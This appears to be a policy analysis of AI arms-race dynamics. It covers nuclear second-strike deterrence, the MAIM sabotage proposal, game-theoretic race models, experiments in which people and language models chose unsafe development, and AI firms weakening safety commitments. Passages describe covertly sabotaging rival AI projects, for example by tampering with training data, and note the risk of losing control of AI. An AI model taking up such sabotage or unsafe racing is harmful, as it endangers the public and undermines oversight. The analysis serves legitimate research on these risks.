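The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. A state that can reliably retaliate with them can refuse almost any demand that threatens its survival, no matter how far behind its other technology is. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the country leading in AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival before losing its lead.

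### Four routes from a lead to power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in most disputes, but they could still respond with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent a nuclear response as well. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly count as a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

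The table gives a rough idea of what each route to power would require.

| Route | What the leader must do | Time and production | Need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Disable many of the rival's networks at once | Weeks or months, with little to manufacture | Very high, because the rival can repair flaws it knows about |
| Disarming a nuclear rival | Destroy nearly all its weapons, cut its command links or shoot down its missiles | Probably years, with many sensors, missiles or interceptors | Very high, because the rival can hide, move or add weapons |
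| Better conventional weapons | Design new weapons and build them in large numbers | Years, with many factories | Moderate, because the rival can copy what it sees |
| Economic scale | Spread AI through the economy and spend the extra income on military strength | Many years, with data centres, power stations and robots | Low |

Cyberattack is the fastest route to power over rivals because software costs almost nothing to copy. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes a possible "splendid first cyber strike", and the RAND testimony to the US Senate adds that it would completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack. But the enemy may still have working missiles. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked or easy to disrupt by hacking. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum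 (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage to an enemy, including in wartime. That record is mostly from before AI became good at finding software flaws, though, and AI can help both attackers and defenders.

New weapons take longer because someone has to build them. An AI might design a better drone in a day, but an army would need hundreds of thousands of them, and China already makes most of the world's small drones. Enemies also adapt. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes for this reason that the military advantage of having AGI first is easy to overstate.

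Economic scale is the slowest route, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that it favours the inventor. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, one used in many industries, than by inventing it. Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900, but the United States became the leading industrial power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and mass production through its factories. Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied similar reasoning to armies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their work as suggesting that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because strength will still depend on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

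If Ding is right, a country whose models are seven months behind could still come out ahead by putting AI to use two years sooner. The argument is weakest where it relies on earlier technologies, which spread slowly because people had to learn to use them. AI that can do an engineer's work might spread much faster. An economic lead could also widen by itself, as in Sytsma's simulations, but that would take years, giving the rival time to respond.

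### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed three ways to take away that ability. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop the weapons that survived.

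Submarines are the hardest target. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. But the defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys or keep its submarines close to home. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could be fatal. Winter-Levy accepts that submarines may be easier to find in some periods. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines.

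The attacker also has to succeed against every target. Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and 100 missile launchers on trucks, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 34% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. The chances may not be independent, because a method that finds one submarine may find them all. But an attacker can't rehearse the whole attack on the real targets, so its leaders would have to trust a system that had never been fully tested.

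Tan contrasts the nuclear standoff with the AGI race. In Tan's formula, a nuclear first strike makes sense only if victory is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike. If I is set to zero, an attacker with a 34% chance of success would have to value victory at almost twice the damage from retaliation, while one with a 90% chance would have to value it at a ninth of that damage.

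Under Tan's winner-takes-all premise, fear of retaliation does not restrain the AGI race, because the loser could not retaliate. But that assumes AGI has already made the loser's nuclear weapons useless. If those weapons still work, the loser keeps its independence, and its share of the prize is well above the zero that Tan assigns it.

The speed of AI progress is the best reason to think nuclear weapons might stop working as a deterrent. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could threaten the balance that has limited wars between great powers since the late 1950s. The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons offer only temporary protection, because a country with much worse AI can't improve its deterrent as fast as the leader learns to defeat it. Lalwani also concedes that very fast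 AI progress could change the calculation.

Whether a lead of a few months is enough therefore depends on how much AI speeds up military engineering as well as research. Suppose building the sensors and missiles needed to disarm a rival would normally take ten years. If AI made the work ten times as fast, it would take one year, which is longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. If AI made it 20 times as fast, it would take six months, and the leader could finish before a rival seven months behind had the AI to design countermeasures. Software might well improve that quickly, but factories and ocean sensors seem less likely to.

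### A prize worth stealing or attacking

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. A rival would then see the project as a threat to its survival and might steal the work, sabotage it or attack the data centres before the leader finished.

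Better security could stop a rival from keeping up through spying, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see its progress, or thought they might win. Rivals who don't understand the stakes aren't racing, so the state has no need to hurry. A project of this scale would be hard to hide. And if rivals think they can win, the race must be close, so the leader has no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States uses part of a two-year lead for safety work.

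Theft is the more likely response. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, with level five needed to keep out the most capable states. They also doubt that a small lead would be enough to defeat a rival. An AI that scores 30 on an imaginary capability scale might defeat one that scores 15 but not one that scores 29. An intelligence explosion could create the larger gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

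Military attack is less certain, since bombing American data centres could start the war that the attacker wanted to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. So *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't prove that a race would lead to war, but it does show that a state can't count on winning a decisive advantage and also expect its rivals to do nothing while it wins.

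Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Racing alone is worth so little because even the winner risks war, loss of control and a coup by whoever controls the AI.

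Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a less reassuring result from similar premises. They start with a game in which racing is always the better choice. After allowing for the risks of racing and the doubtful prize, they give a state a payoff of 3 for either mutual restraint or racing alone, 1 if both sides race and 0 for holding back alone. Racing is then no better than restraint if the rival is certain to hold back, but any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. They stress that only the order of these payoffs matters, but that order is enough to produce this result. So a less decisive prize may not stop a race unless states can also check on each other or penalise racing.

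### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Their proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival approaching a strategic monopoly would disable the rival's AI project. It would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems. It would bomb data centres only if those measures failed.

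They think this deterrent already exists, because sabotage is much easier than protection. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To avoid accidents, governments should make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

But a state has to know when to act, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that governments may not recognize the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence. Companies already keep their strongest models private, and a spy who saw one might not be able to tell how close it was to that threshold.

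Data centres may also become less useful as targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage can only delay progress, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a project needs. If that need falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 17,000 a year from now and fewer than 3,000 in two years. If cyber defences also improve, missile strikes may be the only way left to threaten a project, and a false report about a secret project could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence may be worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looks imminent.

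Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a less aggressive alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could cope even if a rival developed AGI first. This would reduce the winner's advantage without attacking anyone.

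### What makes a state accelerate

The RAND game by Abraham and colleagues shows how these arguments affect the decision to race. Mutual restraint holds only if the shared harm, c, exceeds the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B). That gain shrinks if coming second is worth more (a higher B) or if a country that holds back has a better chance of winning (a higher x).

Suppose c is 20. If the winner takes everything (A = 100 and B = 0) and x is 0.2, accelerating alone gains a country 30, which is more than c, so both race. If the loser's nuclear weapons protect enough of its independence to make B worth 50, the gain falls to 15, which is less than c, and mutual restraint can hold. Restraint can also hold if the winner still takes everything but theft and sabotage make accelerating less effective. If x rises to 0.4, for example, accelerating alone gains only 10.

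Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the payoffs in the same way, but a race can start even if only one thinks the winner takes all. Suppose the United States believes B is zero while China believes it is 60. China expects to gain only 12 by accelerating alone, less than the harm of 20, so it would hold back if the United States did. But the United States expects to gain 30, so it accelerates, and China then does better by accelerating too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that beliefs had a similar effect in RAND's crisis exercises, where participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses.

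Restraint is also harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. In the repeated version of the game, countries earn income from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If accelerating alone gains 30, the harm is 20, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint can hold as long as it brings a country at least 1.1 more ordinary income per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, restraint has to bring at least 10 more.

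The game has a single payoff for inventing AGI and putting it to use, but Ding's argument depends on separating the two. A country that is slow to invent but quick to adopt might have a B close to A, which would give it little reason to hurry. If coming second were better because the follower could avoid the leader's mistakes, the first-mover term would be negative.

### The American nuclear monopoly

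The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years, about seven times as long as China's average lag in AI.

The bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, but there is no good evidence that Stalin planned one. The bomb did not give the United States control over Soviet policy. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. It tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift saved the city.

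One reason the monopoly achieved so little is that the United States had few bombs. Declassified US figures show nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself make the country surrender. The United States had about 170 bombs by the end of that year, but its monopoly was over by then.

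American leaders were also unwilling to start such a war. Some people called for one, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. And the United States didn't know how little time it had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. Soviet scientists tested one eight weeks after that estimate, using a design that spies had taken from the American project.

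The comparison may understate what an AI lead could do. An atomic bomb can't help build more bombs, but superintelligence might speed up work on every kind of weapon. A state can also copy software as fast as it can find chips to run it. And leaders who would never destroy 70 cities might be willing to shut down a rival's military networks if they thought few people would die.

But in other ways, an AI leader would face a harder task than the United States did in 1945. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, so the United States could have kept its monopoly by preventing one country from building its first bomb. To gain a strategic monopoly today, the United States would have to neutralize the hundreds of warheads China has and the thousands Russia has.

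## Do rivals cut safety when the race is close or the prize is shared?

Race models assume that competitors give up safety for speed when this improves their position. Evidence from a laboratory game and from science suggests that many people do, even when they lose fairly little by coming second. Scientists rush to publish before their rivals, although the second team gets nearly half the credit. There is less evidence on AI companies. Some have written policies that let them loosen safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones, but outsiders can seldom show that competition made a particular model less safe.

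### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of strangers to play two companies developing a technology. Each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

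Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who chose the unsafe option half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

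The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. The table shows how often they chose the unsafe option after the first round. It also shows what players would earn on average, calculated from the rules, if they made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe | Participants' unsafe choices |
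|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

Incentives differed greatly between groups, but people's behaviour hardly did. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference between them. They added the 10% group later. South Africans made up 69% of that group but only 23% and 43% of the other two, so its slightly higher rate of unsafe choices may partly reflect who took part.

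The high maximum risk may have deterred so few people partly because a player could win without making unsafe choices very often. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice lets a player finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback but earns an average of 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe in every round.

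People also responded less sharply to incentives than theory predicts. In a simulation where players tended to copy whichever strategy earned most, 99% of choices were unsafe at a 10% maximum, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The simulation came close to the real results only when its players gave much less weight to earnings and often chose at random. If people respond just as weakly to the size of the prize, sharing it would reduce the danger less than the formulas predict.

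### Copying a rival and falling behind

The clearest pattern in the experiment was imitation. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had made one in the previous round, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The effect is much weaker in a second analysis that accounts for some pairs being more careless than others throughout the race.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose the safe option, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option while their rival chose the safe one, those further ahead seemed, if anything, more likely to choose the unsafe option again. Fernández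 Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

The setback also hurt only the careless winner, so the experiment shows how people gamble with their own earnings but not whether they would endanger everyone else to win. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own £2, or less careful because others would bear most of the harm.

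### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54%, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

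Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk far more sharply than people did. It chose the unsafe option 33% of the time on average, but almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

Some models also played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These figures give little support to the idea that each extra competitor adds danger. However, the earnings in each round also changed with the number of companies, so the figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

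I would not use these rates to predict how an AI system would behave if it helped to run a company. Telling the models that their company's executive liked taking risks, rather than avoiding them, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, a taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, predicted almost nothing. The models also may not have understood the game. Another model the researchers tested, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

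Both studies gave the whole prize to whoever finished ahead, so the central question of whether people take fewer risks when the loser gets a share remains untested in this game. Splitting the prize would be an easy way to test it. If the winner got 55 units and the loser 45, a single unsafe choice against a careful rival would earn about 59 units when the maximum risk is 90%, no more than staying careful would. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments with other kinds of contest, in which people often took bigger risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

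### How much scientists lose by coming second

Competition between scientists offers a field test in which careers are at stake. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until around publication, usually two to six months later. This let Hill and Stein find 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before any had published it.

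The papers that came second received 21% fewer citations than the winners, which left them with 44% of the pair's total. They were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. Measured by citations alone, the winner's margin is about 0.2, where 1 would mean that the loser gets nothing.

A laboratory's reputation also affected its share of citations more than finishing first did. When a well-known laboratory beat an unknown one, it received 65% of the citations. When the unknown laboratory won, it received only 46%, less than the well-known laboratory it had beaten.

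Scientists expect being beaten to publication to be much worse than it is. When Hill and Stein asked 822 of them what would happen if a rival published first, they predicted on average a 59% loss of citations. They also put the chance of this between submission and publication at 27%, although it appears from the records to be about 3%. Multiplying the two predictions gives an expected loss of 16% of a paper's citations, against a true figure of about 0.6%. Scientists were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their answers only with the most similar cases in the database.

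Some of this fear may be reasonable. Scientists on the losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, or 34% fewer if they were new to the field. The database misses anyone who gave up after a rival published, so the full penalty for losing may be larger than 21%. But the gap between belief and reality is wide enough to suggest that scientists race for a bigger prize than they would actually win.

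### Does shared credit stop scientists from rushing?

It doesn't seem to. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the same database to measure how competition affects quality. The database scores each structure on its precision and its fit to the experimental data, so the scores don't depend on the protein's importance. Proteins that looked likely to attract many citations drew more competitors. Scientists finished the structures of those proteins more than two months faster than those of the least promising ones, but the structures were of lower quality.

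Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein compared ordinary scientists with publicly funded groups whose job was to add a wide variety of structures to the database, and who cared less about publishing first. These groups spent longer on promising proteins, while ordinary scientists spent less time on them. By this comparison, competition made scientists finish the most promising structures over four months (about 20%) sooner. It also lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average structure down to around the bottom third.

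A survey experiment found a similar result. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a random subset that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing. These scientists said they would finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely said 17. The scientists who expected a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower overall. The drop was between 5% and 10% for the more important steps, such as repeating the main experiment. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed, from ecology to optics, gave similar answers.

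Scientists in a close race cut their time by about a third but said they would keep most of their checks. People may not admit to cutting corners in a survey, but the answers suggest that much of the extra speed can come from other changes, such as working harder or attempting less. Race models in which every gain in speed reduces safety by the same amount leave out this possibility.

In Hill and Stein's model, scientists finish sooner when the winner gets much more credit than the loser, when rivals start close together, and when rivals are more likely to exist. Sharing the credit more evenly weakens only the first of these pressures, so it isn't enough to stop the rush. AI companies that can copy one another within months face the other two as well.

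Some journals now promise to consider papers from teams that a rival has just beaten to publication, which makes the prize more equal without removing any competitors. Comparing the quality of work before and after these promises would be a more direct test of the effects of sharing a prize than anything available on AI.

Other teams later repaired most of the damage in structural biology by producing better versions, which closed about 75% of the gap in quality at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. Repeating the project would not repair the harm from a catastrophic AI accident.

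### Do thin profits make companies less safe?

A contested market could also reduce safety by leaving companies with less money to spend on it. Race models mostly omit this effect and assume that a smaller prize only gives companies less reason to hurry.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for a link between profit and safety in the records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher in one year was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next. Accident rates were already falling by about 7% a year, so a drop in margin of that size offset roughly a year of improvement.

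The estimate is uncertain enough that chance could just about explain it. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both profits and safety. The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. If AI companies behave the same way, followers that sell at close to running cost would be a bigger worry than the leaders.

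Airlines competed more after the United States stopped regulating their routes and fares in 1978, but Rose found no sign that accident risk increased. However, the government continued to regulate safety, and passengers, staff and insurers had reasons to punish a dangerous airline. AI developers face much looser rules, and a serious accident could harm many people who never bought their products.

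Later research complicates the link with profit. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its financial target. According to BYU, the chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% an airline was above or below its target. Madsen thinks people take risks to meet a goal when they are close to it, perhaps without realizing it. In AI, this would suggest that the most dangerous time is the weeks before a launch date or before a company overtakes its rival, whatever its profits.

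### What AI companies have promised and done

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to cover the case where another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that in this case "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

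Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. Its weakest condition is the one about overall risk, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total. The condition is therefore easiest to meet when risk is already high. OpenAI's managers would also make the decision themselves, since the *Preparedness Framework* lets them accept or reject an internal safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

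The clause shows that OpenAI would consider loosening its safeguards, but not that it has done so. The clause may still matter because the company later described the framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that some of the company's internal practices go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI would be freest to relax those practices.

Anthropic added a similar clause to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2024. In February 2026 it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan told Time that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic changed its policy and gave competition as a reason. But a weaker promise doesn't by itself show that any of Anthropic's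 models became less safe.

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4.

Testing can take less time without getting worse. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, and The Decoder describes OpenAI's plan for automated tests that can keep up with frequent updates, backed by more thorough reviews. An update to an existing model may also need less testing than a new model. But automated tests can only check for problems that someone has thought of, and some dangers take time to find.

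The reason the tests became shorter is harder to establish. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google's timetable affected its own. The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, but a company might also hurry to please investors or to start earning money from an expensive model, or because earlier models had caused less trouble than it feared.

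Companies don't always choose speed, either. Anthropic limited access to Mythos for safety reasons, although OpenAI was close behind.

If companies published how long they tested each model and which known problems remained at release, outsiders could better judge how often competition leads companies to cut safety work. They could check whether tests became shorter when a rival was only weeks away, and whether a company with a comfortable lead used the time to be more careful, as Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expected.

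## How do risk estimates change when the prize is contested?

A contested prize gives each developer less reason to hurry, but it can also attract more developers and keep them closer together in the race. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models both the prize and the number of competitors, so it can show how much one effect offsets the other. In its main scenario, making early arrival half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, but increasing the number of labs from three to five then raises it to about 66%.

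### What a lab weighs up

Gan models the period between when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

Slower research lengthens the period, which lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives but also exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer. Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. When labs spend half their computing power on capability research, a month's delay lowers H by about 0.11 through learning and raises it by about 0.03 through exposure, for a net reduction of about 0.08, or 8% a month in Gan's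 units.

A lab's expected payoff is e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. The second discounts the payoff for the time the lab takes to arrive, which is T months at a monthly rate of r. B is what a lab is worth even if it loses the contest, Π is the extra prize for winning, and p is the lab's chance of winning. In the main scenario Π is three times B, so a loser gets a quarter of what the winner gets, and the winner's margin is 0.75.

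Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. At κ = 0, arrival dates don't affect who wins, and at a very high κ the first lab to arrive almost always wins. Gan's main scenario sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. This is well short of winner-take-all, since a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

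From these pieces Gan derives a hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a racing lab demands before it will accept another month's delay:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, or Π/(Π + NB). The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by slowing down alone:

- It removes only 1/N of the hazard that the industry would remove if every lab slowed down.
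- It loses r by waiting a month and κ(N − 1)π/N through its worse odds of winning.

Setting the gain equal to the loss and multiplying by N gives the hurdle. With three labs, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. If a common rule made every lab slow down together, no lab would lose ground to another, and the hurdle would be 0.25% a month.

### From 75% to 49%, or to 12%

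The table shows Gan's results when the prize or the number of labs changes. Research can take at most 95% of a lab's computing power, because safety always takes 5%.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Months between milestones | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, main scenario | 8.25% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Arriving first half as decisive | 4.5% | 8% | 29 | 49% |
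| Prize share cut from 0.50 to 0.25 | 4.5% | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Arriving first twice as decisive | 15.75% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Five labs | 12.5% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The two contested cases give the same 49% because κ and π enter the hurdle only as a product. A less decisive head start therefore slows the labs exactly as much as a smaller prize does. Cutting the prize share to 0.25 reduces Π from three times B to equal B, which lowers the winner's margin from 0.75 to 0.5.

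Doubling κ, which makes the race more decisive, raises the risk by six percentage points to 81%, while halving it lowers the risk by 26 points. When κ is doubled, the labs already put everything they can into research, so even a pure winner-take-all race would be no riskier.

### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% is an assumption, not a forecast. Gan takes both it and the 18 months from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are far lower, at 5% to 10%, though their questions weren't about a race at full speed.

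Nobody has measured κ either. Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research and chose the κ that makes them do so. Impatience and the shared hazard account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25% hurdle, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5. The model therefore shows what reward for speed would explain such a race, but not that AI companies face that reward.

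Gan also estimates how much of the extra risk, compared with a common rule, comes from the contest and how much from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for others. The split depends on which cause is removed first, because each makes the other worse. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the 6% risk under a common rule. If the labs first take full account of the danger they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

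Gan repeats the exercise for a scenario in which the race carries a 25% risk. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to about 10%, which closes 69% of the gap to a common rule. Removing it second closes 20%, and the average of the two orders is 44%. So if AI is less dangerous than the main scenario assumes, the prize explains less than half of the extra risk, and a contested market can do less to reduce it.

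The κ that fits the 25% scenario is also tiny, about 1% a month. A year's head start would multiply a lab's odds by only 1.12, yet the labs would still use half their computing power for research. When labs see only moderate danger, almost any reward for arriving first makes them hurry.

In the model, labs receive nothing until they reach the second milestone. This makes the 12% figure hard to believe as a description of real companies. To reach that figure, labs would have to use only a third of 1% of their computing power for capability research for more than four years. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a company that slowed down that much would lose its customers to any rival that didn't. Current income also gives companies some reasons for caution, because a catastrophe would end it and chips that serve paying customers can't train the next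 model.

### When the smaller prize brings more labs

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, doubling the number of teams cancels a halving of the winner's margin. Gan's model has a similar offset, but a larger field only partly cancels the effect of a smaller prize. Halving κ lowers the hurdle for three labs from 8.25% to 4.5% a month. Suppose cheap copying then lets two more labs compete, while Π stays at three times B. The prize share π falls to 0.375 because five labs now each have a B to lose. The hurdle becomes 5 × 0.25% + 3.75% × 4 × 0.375, or about 6.9% a month.

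Adding two labs pushes the risk back up. Each lab now accounts for a fifth of the industry's hazard instead of a third, so slowing down alone achieves less. Each also has four rivals that could take the prize, instead of two. In Gan's results, a hurdle of about 6.8% corresponds to a 66% risk, so the two new labs undo roughly two thirds of the improvement.

That calculation assumes that five labs create no more total hazard than three would at the same speed. Gan also considers the case where each new lab adds as much hazard as an existing one. Each lab then races less hard, with a hurdle of about 4.1%, but more labs could cause a disaster.

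The next table applies both assumptions to the 75% and 25% scenarios. Several figures come from applying Gan's formulas and interpolating between published results, so they could be off by a point or two.

| Case | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs, before any change | 75% | 25% |
| Arriving first half as decisive, three labs | 49% | 17% |
| Half as decisive, five labs, same total hazard | 66% | 29% |
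| Half as decisive, five labs, each adding its own hazard | 64% | 26% |
| Winner takes all, three labs | 81% | 29% |

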